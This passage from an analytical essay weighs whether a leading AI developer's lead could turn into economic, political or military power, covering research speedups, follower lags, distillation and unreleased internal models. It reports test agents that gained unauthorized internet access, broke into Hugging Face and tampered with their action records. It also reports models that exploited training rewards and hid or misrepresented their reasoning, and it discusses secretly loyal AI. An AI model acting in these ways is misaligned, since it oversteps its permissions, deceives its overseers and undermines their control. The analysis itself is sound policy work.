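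Some of the delay comes from experiments. In a training run, some calculations need the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but do not shorten each one. The thinking itself also adds to the delay. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decisions all include steps that a computer cannot efficiently carry out in parallel.

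If a fraction *s* of a project has to happen in sequence, and *N* workers divide the rest perfectly, the project runs

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

times as fast as it would with one worker. With *s* at 10%, ten workers make it 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. A million workers still cannot make it ten times as fast.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same 10% to explain Amodei's prediction that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. It treats the need to reach new insights in sequence as a limit set by the logic of discovery, which no number of agents can remove. But faster agents could get through the sequence sooner. If each agent thought ten times as fast and the sequential part consisted only of thinking, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold, though faster thinking would hardly help if that part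 consisted of waiting for cells to grow. The 10% is an assumption, and the true share probably varies a lot between fields.

There is little direct evidence on how AI research scales with the number of agents. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), one automated laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached an accuracy of 78.2%. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8%. The three reached each milestone sooner but sometimes duplicated one another's experiments. Tripling the work added only 1.6 percentage points. An experiment with three laboratories running 2025 models can't establish the limit for millions of stronger agents. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

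These limits apply less to ordinary production. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, whereas two teams that discover the same algorithm have made only one discovery. Translating documents, answering customers and checking separate programs for security flaws are all easy to divide among many copies of an AI model. A large stock of compute should therefore help a developer out-produce its rivals more reliably than it helps the developer beat them in research.

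A larger stock of computing power could still give a developer a substantial research advantage. With λ at 3/4, a developer with ten times as many automated researchers as its rival would progress about 5.6 times as fast from the same starting point. With ten times the hardware, it could also run ten times as many experiments, so it would be less likely to run short of them than a developer that only made its software more efficient.

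### Coordination among copies

Human organizations have trouble using very large workforces. If each of 1,000 people has to send information to every other, they need 999,000 one-way links. Sending everything through a head office requires far fewer links, but gives the managers there more to read than they can absorb. Employees may also pursue their own interests, hold back what they know or leave for a competitor. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm stops growing when doing one more task itself costs more than paying someone else to do it.

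*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* predicts that AI agents will weaken this limit because they can communicate quickly. That would help any company that uses agents, even if it buys them from several developers. A commenter on the post gives two reasons why copies from a single developer should coordinate better still. One copy can create others and delegate work to them if they reliably follow instructions, and copies that share values can trust one another. Agents from competing developers may lack both advantages.

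Trammell gives practical reasons to expect easier coordination. New copies can start with the same training and background information as existing ones, and can exchange code and experiment records without years of education. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor. He expects a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together usefully.

Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which copies coordinated without being told to. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident supports the claim about coordination, but it includes no comparison with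 agents from different companies. It is also a bad sign for a developer that wants to direct millions of agents.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may all miss the same flaw in a plan. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones. But more varied agents might find it harder to predict and trust one another, which would remove part of the advantage of using copies.

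*The Novelty Bottleneck* reaches a related conclusion about human teams. As AI makes each person more productive, the best team size shrinks, because another person contributes less than the team loses to extra coordination.

### Whether AI would centralize decisions

Even a perfectly coordinated company needs to know what is happening where it operates. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed, because much of it belongs to particular people in particular places. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this objection by turning know-how into data that a head office can copy, and by processing far more of that data than human managers can. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales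 records.

Their model compares a business whose head office owns the assets with one whose local managers own them. Let *m* be the factor by which joint direction increases the return on a manager's effort, and *a* the share of that return the manager could get alone. When the head office has the necessary knowledge, central ownership is certain to produce more value if

*m* > 1 + 3*a*

If managers could get a fifth of the return on their own, for example, coordination would need to raise the return by more than 60% to guarantee that centralization was better. Centralization can still be better below that threshold, for instance when the head office's contribution matters most. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions, though much of the research on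 rising concentration concerns earlier information technology.

Some forces in the same model favour decentralization. If local knowledge can't leave the person who has it, the business produces more value when that person also owns the assets that depend on it. A café manager who owns the ovens keeps some of the benefit of learning what the neighbourhood likes, even if she falls out with the franchise, so she has more reason to learn than she would under central ownership. Local control is also more attractive when a unit can do well alone and gains little from coordinating with others. And if people at the centre still make the final decisions, they can consider only so much information.

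A developer that replaced the café manager with a copy of its model might not need to give the copy a share of the profits. But the developer would still need the manager's knowledge, and she would have little reason to teach the system that will replace her.

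## Whether the leading developer's advantage would grow or shrink

Rivals can also automate their research and buy more chips. Premise 2 holds only if they fail to keep up. Whether they keep up depends on how long they take to reach each point the leader has passed, and on how much further the leader gets in the meantime.

### A fixed lead at a faster pace

If AI progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead over a rival would be worth 30 months of progress at today's pace. Thirty months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its best model was GPT-4. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 about 158 points on its capabilities index and GPT-4 about 122.

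A simple example shows what the follower can do about this. The leader starts three months ahead, and its pace suddenly rises tenfold. The follower can accelerate, copy the leader, or do both. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so suppose that copying closes a fixed share *c* of the gap each month. Then

monthly change in the gap = leader's pace − follower's own pace − *c* × gap

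The table gives the gap in months of progress at today's pace.

| What the follower does | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps today's pace | 30 | 111 |
| Accelerates tenfold after three months | 30 | 30 |
| Keeps today's pace, copies 5% of the gap a month | 28 | 83 |
| Keeps today's pace, copies 25% of the gap a month | 20 | 34 |
| Accelerates after three months, copies 25% a month throughout | 20 | 2 |

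Copying alone stops the gap from growing forever, but it leaves the follower well behind. If the follower closes 25% of the gap each month by copying, the gap levels off at 36 months of progress; at 5%, it levels off at 180. A follower that both accelerates and copies almost catches up within a year. These percentages are illustrative, and a real follower might find copying harder as the gap widened, for instance because it lacked the compute to train the larger models it had learned to build.

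The gap also narrows when progress slows. If the leader returned to today's pace after a year, a follower that had accelerated three months after the leader did would be only three months of progress behind by month 15, even without copying anything. The leader would therefore have a limited time to use its advantage.

But a follower with fewer chips may accelerate more slowly. With the growth values Chan and colleagues use, a developer whose software was improving half as fast when it automated its research would need 30 months instead of 15 for a tenfold speed-up. The lead would then lengthen in calendar time as well.

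### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, compares trailing the leader in AI to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind faces less wind. A follower can read about promising techniques, adopt efficiency gains the leader has proven, and train on the same specialized data at lower cost. It can also skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change employers, and some of it spreads through conversation.

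Distillation is a more direct method, in which the follower sends questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026). The FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies dispute that distillation explains their progress.

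A distilled model may not match the original in every field. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason.

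A rival could catch up even faster by stealing the weights of the leader's best model. It would immediately have a model as good as the leader's, at least until the leader trained a better one, but it would still need chips to run many copies.

Open-weight models spread capability without theft. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth. A company that can run such a model on its own chips can also use it for AI research.

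ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow. On these figures, copying of all kinds halves the lag, but that would not be enough to keep followers close if progress became very fast. At ten times today's pace, a lag of six and a half months would equal 65 months of progress at today's pace.

### How far behind followers are

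Most estimates measure the lag as the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or by eight points on its index. Closed models had not always gained eight points in four months; OpenAI took more than eight months to do so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

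CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The probability that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, gave equal weight to five fields, and committed to its tests before seeing the results. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own selection of tests implied a gap of only about two months. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored within three percentage points of each other on three mathematics tests, but on CAISI's unpublished test of translating software into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

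On CAISI's capability scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

Later measurements give a similar range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a model released in June. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* combined 70 short hacking tasks with longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures and also lists a seven-month lag on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

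| Published | Source | Follower | Field | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Overall | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Overall | 4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
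| December 2026 | ChinaTalk | Chinese developers | Overall | 6–7 |

The rows use different tests and different followers, so they don't show a clear trend. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, which suggests that open models caught up somewhat in hacking. It warned that this is weak evidence of whether they will match the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

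Comparisons of scores disagree more sharply. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model trailed the best US one by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9% in May. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that in late November the leading US model had 65 points and the leading Chinese model 47 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A recent change to the firm's tests had slightly lowered the Chinese scores. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to foreign chips and US companies have improved their defences against distillation.

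A reasonable central estimate seems to be that Chinese developers' public models lag the leaders' by about six months. Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders for at least a year but have not matched them in every area.

### What could widen the gap

A better model earns more money, which buys chips and staff for the next one. Noahpinion's April 2026 essay *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* argues that cybersecurity could make this loop stronger. If hackers can use a powerful model, a bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, and will pay a lot for it. It predicts a similar effect in trading, lawsuits and other fields where customers compete directly.

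The essay also observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling away while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. That had changed by September, when Meta was among the companies whose newest models ranked above Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth in two months. Google and Meta can also pay for AI research with advertising profits, so they do not need a leading model to fund the next attempt.

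Compute could widen the gap more reliably. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a compute advantage turns into an advantage in algorithms, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. As AI does more of the research, developers with more chips can also run more AI researchers. Anthropic thinks the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed loopholes in chip export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit from both policies, but its range is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of a 13 to 14 month lead if China could not follow the US.

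Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US compute advantage over China at about nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI improves. But each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so ChinaTalk argues that US developers could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than one might expect. By the same reasoning, nine times the compute may put the US only a few steps ahead. Several US developers also share this national advantage, so it does little to put any one of them ahead of the others.

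### Models that stay inside the company

Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than its best available one. The company had no plan to release it and was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A later Axios report, on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, it described unreleased models far more capable than the companies' public ones. Employees were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* also reports. They were concerned about safety because the models had learned to exploit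 the reward systems used in training, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations.

Internal-only use would give these companies an advantage that the published lags do not capture. A follower six months behind the best public model is a year behind a developer that has kept a better model to itself for six months. In the example with the tenfold leader, cutting the share a follower copies each month from 25% to 5% widened the gap after a year from 34 to 83 months of progress. ChinaTalk likewise expects that longer delays before release would preserve the US lead, and perhaps extend it, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from.

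A leader that keeps its model secret loses revenue and what it would have learned from customers' use of the model. Employees can still leave with what they know, and a thief can still take the weights. A developer also cannot get the full benefit of a model it does not trust. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model unreleased does not necessarily make it safe. Business Today reported that Anthropic also delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

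These models also give Anthropic and OpenAI little advantage over each other, because both have them. They matter more for the two companies' lead over developers that depend on copying.

### Arguments over whether a lead lasts

Amodei's argument that AI concentrates power would apply even if developers kept nothing secret. Amodei accepts that open weights help somewhat, but thinks they mostly shift power to whoever has the most compute (roughly the leading developers, and perhaps the hardware companies). If anyone could download the world's best model, a company with a million chips could still run ten times as many copies as a company with 100,000, and get about ten times as much done on work that copies can divide among themselves.

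A company that sells closed models has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that such companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. The reasoning about chips still seems right, but open weights reduce the leader's advantage more than he allows. The leader cannot cut off a rival that has downloaded the weights or charge it for using them. The rival can rent chips from several cloud companies, and some tasks need only a few copies of a good model. Because several companies own very large numbers of chips, his argument is a better reason to expect a small group of powerful developers than a single one.

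Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is more doubtful that any lead can last. He criticizes the idea that countries should give up safety rules to win an AI race, which assumes that moving faster for a short time produces a lasting advantage. He thinks AI spreads too easily for that, citing a fall in the performance gap between US and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

These percentages compare benchmark scores, which measure an advantage poorly. A model that scores 98% on a test makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96%. When researchers measured the lag in months, it did not disappear in 2026. Abiri is right that a given capability usually reaches followers within a year, but by then the leaders have developed newer ones. This remaining lead matters less to his argument about national policy than to a developer that could do a great deal with a few months'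 advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of a race to human-level AI could dominate everyone else. They note that if it could not, the losers might eventually catch up. This objection to premise 2 is weaker than it may appear, because followers could survive long enough to catch up without the gap ever closing. It does give a reason to doubt that a large capability gap would let the leader dominate its rivals before its own progress slowed.

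Competition between US developers is the most relevant evidence, because premise 2 depends on the leader's nearest rival. In Epoch AI's May data, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 160, with overlapping margins of error. CAISI found no consistent leader in hacking. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, scored 57% on building exploits, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 scored 71% to Mythos Preview's 66% on a broader set of security challenges. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above the best Chinese model.

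So far, no developer has shown a public lead over all of its rivals that looks hard to overcome. But during this period, progress was at most about twice as fast as before, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is typical. At ten times today's pace, a one-month lead would equal ten months of progress at today's pace, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A rival that far behind could probably still compete for many customers. With a three-month lead, the rival would in effect be offering GPT-4 against GPT-5.5. We cannot determine from public benchmarks which case better describes Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither company has released its strongest models.

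## How an advantage in AI could become economic, political or military power

A developer that sells GPT-5.5 while its nearest rival sells GPT-4 will win most of the customers who need a good model, but a court can still fine it and the police can still enter its offices. Premise 3 holds that the developer can use its better AI to gain sources of power outside the AI market, such as factories, weapons or influence over officials. Acquiring any of these takes more than intelligence, and the slowest step limits how far the developer gets before rivals catch up.

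### From AI labour to revenue and compute

A developer could gain economic power by selling its models' work, buying chips with the proceeds, and using the chips to train better models and run more copies. The table shows how quickly sales have grown, using run-rate revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* supply most of the earlier figures. The latest are from two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's August figure is the Bloomberg figure that Kahn cites.

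| Date | Anthropic ($ billion a year) | OpenAI ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 9 | over 20 |
| April 2026 | over 30 | |
| May 2026 | over 47 | |
| August 2026 | 65 | over 40 |
| End of September 2026 | | about 50 |
| End of October 2026 | about 81 | |
| End of November 2026 | | about 50 |

The two companies may calculate run rates differently, so the trend within each column is more informative than a comparison between the columns. Anthropic's revenue rose ninefold in ten months. It doubled about every two months until May, but at the average pace since then it would take six to eight months to double. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*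 (Ehsan, 2026).

Much of this money goes into compute. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute. It therefore spent nearly $10 billion on compute in three months. EconoTimes reports that the company has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year, which is more than its run-rate revenue in October.

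These contracts will give Anthropic enormous computing power if revenue keeps growing, but they could ruin the company if revenue stalls. They also make Anthropic dependent on Amazon, Google and Nvidia for the chips that run its models, and Google sells a competing model.

Competition limits what a developer can earn. OpenAI has cut prices on some models to win customers from Anthropic and Chinese developers. In December 2025, Noahpinion raised the possibility that AI would become a vital but low-margin business like airlines or solar power. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11% is respectable, but lower than one would expect from a company with no serious rivals. Its reported revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, about 2.4 times the October rate. Reaching that target would make Anthropic one of the largest companies in the world, but still far too small to dominate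 an economy.

### Growth outside the AI industry

A developer that wanted to dominate the economy would have to expand into industries where thinking is only one of the inputs. Tom Davidson works out what this would take in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts with countries. At present, economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes, so if US output is eight times the UK's today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. A simple version of this is

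growth rate of *Y* = *k* × *Y*

where *Y* is output and *k* is a constant. Starting from *Y*₀, output after time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Suppose one country begins with 60% of world output and everyone else, trading together, has 40%. When the leader's output has grown tenfold, its share is 86%, and when it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. The leader does not need to attack anyone or break any international rule. The formula behind these figures, like the growth model for software, must stop holding before output becomes infinite, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

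The result changes if the other countries trade with one another. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so together they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. To outgrow them, the leader would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the US to about 70%.

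No country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-production machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a temporary loss of output, or decouple gradually, if the reward was lasting dominance.

Davidson is less sure that a leading country could keep its technology from spreading. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. To earn the most from its AI, an American company would have it teach workers in, say, a German factory to build better robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but it would give up revenue and risk losing customers to Chinese developers. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated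 effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A company might find secrecy easier. A commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI does all the sensitive work, no human employee will know enough to leak it. The same commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. That condition is harder for a company to meet, since it operates on some government's territory.

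A company also starts with much less. In Forethought's scenario, it first gains a monopoly on the best AI, then has to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world combined before the monopoly ends. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company had $1 trillion of capital and nine months left, its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

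Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after the arrival of human-level AI. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years even if everyone else's capital stayed the same. The $1 trillion starting point is also generous, because it is about 12 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue. Davidson later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible with the much stronger AI that would follow a software intelligence explosion. He still considers it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, though "surprisingly plausible".

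### Lobbying, persuasion and authority

The political route can be much quicker, because an official can drop an investigation in an afternoon. In Forethought's scenario, the company uses its months or years of monopoly to lobby the government, fight antitrust cases and make officials rely on its services. It can truthfully say that disrupting its business would damage the economy. By April 2026, Anthropic already had more than 1,000 business customers each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. These customers would all have a reason to complain if a regulator switched off the models they used.

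Governments are becoming customers too. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts the US Defense Department signed that year with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. With four suppliers, the department could replace one without giving up AI. If premise 2 held and only one of them had a model good enough for the job, the department would have to accept worse tools or bargain with that company.

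A developer could also use its AI to persuade people directly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this would give it much of an advantage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeat their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests or at forecasting political events. They think skilled people with simple tools are already close to the limit of what is possible in these tasks, so extra computation would help less than it does in chess.

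Scott Alexander, a member of the AI Futures Project, objects that evolution never selected humans to make the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and people keep improving their tools, including AI.

Even if it is hard to persuade people to act against their interests, a company seeking political influence has an easier task. An official who worries about jobs, or about losing to China, may already half agree with the developer. A developer with millions of AI workers could draft a tailored argument for every legislator and answer every government consultation in detail, even if none of its arguments were better than a good lobbyist's.

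But a developer can have influence without having authority. The EA Forum post *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A president can command an army because millions of people accept the government as legitimate, regardless of how well he reasons. A developer cannot gain that acceptance by training a better model. It can advise people who have authority, fund their campaigns or make itself necessary to them, but they may still turn against it.

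### Needing the leader's AI for protection against it

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a developer could become necessary even to the people responsible for controlling it. Police need cars because criminals have them, and Cotra argues that institutions will need AI for the same reason. Software companies already use AI to find and repair the flaws that AI can discover. Auditors may need it to detect fraud too fast or subtle for people to follow, and police may need it to counter drones that can hunt down anyone.

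As long as several companies have similar models, an institution can use one company's AI to guard against another's. This protection fails if one company automates AI research a few months early and progress then becomes very fast. Its AI could become so much better than its rivals' that neither human institutions nor other models could defend against it. In Cotra's example, people would have to rely on Claude for protection from Claude. Law enforcement and the military would depend on that one company. If its AI were loyal to the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the government would in effect be run by double agents.

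The argument holds even if the AI never betrays anyone. If a police force has no substitute for a product, the supplier can gain a lot by threatening to delay the next version. But the argument does need a very large capability gap, which Cotra says repeatedly depends on how fast progress becomes. A small gap seems most likely to matter in hacking. Kimi K3 rivalled the best US models at front-end coding but was far behind them at hacking.

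The comparison with police cars also shows a weakness in the argument, because police can catch criminals who have faster cars by using radios, roadblocks and more officers. Similarly, a government with inferior AI could still arrest a company's executives or cut the power to its data centers. It would need the leader's AI only for threats it could not stop by physical means, or if it discovered the problem after its own systems had come to depend on the company.

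Secret loyalties would also be hard to arrange while many people worked on each model, since any of them might notice and tell someone. Automated research weakens this check because fewer employees understand what the company is training. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks governments are more likely to nationalize AI companies, partly or fully, than to be overpowered by them. In that case, the same dependence would benefit whoever controlled the executive branch. Cotra proposes rules on who may use a company's internal models and whom those models must obey.

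### Hacking and new weapons

A developer could turn its AI into military power most quickly through cyber operations, because they require no factories. With an unreleased model, it could find software flaws before anyone else and break into systems before their owners fixed them. Noahpinion reports that Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was too good at hacking, and that the model had reportedly found serious flaws that experts had missed for decades.

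With that access, a developer could steal money or secrets, or sabotage a competitor's training runs, which Forethought lists as one way to keep a monopoly. The published tests cover attacks on simulated networks and exploits against browser software, so they are weak evidence of whether AI could disable an army's communications. A successful attack would also give the government a reason to use force. Police could still enter a data center after their database was hacked, unless the attack was broad enough to prevent them from organizing.

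New weapons could pose a larger threat but would take longer. Cotra considers it plausible that a company with exclusive use of a vast superintelligent workforce could rapidly develop weapons that threatened the US military. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates how fast this might happen by calculating that, if twentieth-century history had run ten times faster, the United States would have dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began.

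But not all research would speed up equally. The same essay predicts the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and simulation, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Weapons have to work in bad weather and against an enemy who adapts, so designers need physical tests. Manufacturers then have to build the weapons in quantity. The real Manhattan Project had to construct plants to make its bomb material, and some of that work, such as waiting for concrete to set, would have taken just as long with better physicists.

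Building weapons is also hard to hide, much harder than developing software. A company building a million drones would need suppliers, land and electricity, and its government would have strong national security reasons to stop it.

### Nuclear retaliation as a limit

Even a highly advanced arsenal might not allow its owner to dominate a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the claim that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, military capability must improve very quickly, because other states could match gradual progress, and the new technology must be able to prevent nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman point out that the US might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to lose a major city. To dominate China, the US would have to be confident that almost no Chinese missile would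 survive an attack or reach its target.

Rivals who believed that someone was about to achieve this would have good reason to act first. In the dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe, rivals may keep pace with the leader if they can steal its technology, but if they cannot, they may attack data centers and chip factories with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Secrecy would make an attack less likely, but the project's energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Rivals would also be less likely to attack if they thought they could win the race, but then the leader would not be far ahead.

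Nuclear deterrence is a strong objection to the idea that one company could dominate the world, because the company would have to defeat it while other states were trying to stop the company. The objection matters much less if the company wants only to escape its own government's control. A government would not fire a nuclear missile at a data center on its own territory, so the company would not need a defence against one. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup more likely to succeed.

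### Whether better AI brings power quickly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor question whether capability leads to power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that it matters more than intelligence in assessing AI's effects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that people and organizations will keep most of the control, and that a growing share of human work will consist of directing AI.

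In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. A developer builds a capable model, someone turns it into a product, users learn to work with it, and finally organizations and laws adapt. A better model mainly speeds up the first stage. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. They argue that an AI cannot remove limits outside itself by improving its own design.

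They also object to evidence of rapid adoption that counts only how many people have access to AI. Almost a year after OpenAI first released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. A survey found that 12% of US doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar delays in medicine, where diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely.

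The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It says that doctors did not wait for their hospitals to buy approved software, and that one study found 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The other survey's figure was 12%, probably in part because the two surveys asked about different uses. The AI Futures Project also argues that wide adoption is unnecessary at first. In its scenario, adoption by AI companies, government officials and the military matters most, and the companies face few obstacles to using their own models.

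It also disputes that slow learning is unavoidable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let early versions practise everywhere. But a teenager can learn to drive passably in 10 or 20 hours. AI that learned as efficiently as people would need far less practice, so part of the delay may come from weaknesses in current AI that a developer could fix.

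Much depends on how the developer uses its advantage. A developer that sells AI to hospitals has to go through all four of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, but one that uses AI for its own research or to search for software flaws can skip most of them. Building robots or weapons still involves the physical delays. Even the AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers to adoption, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

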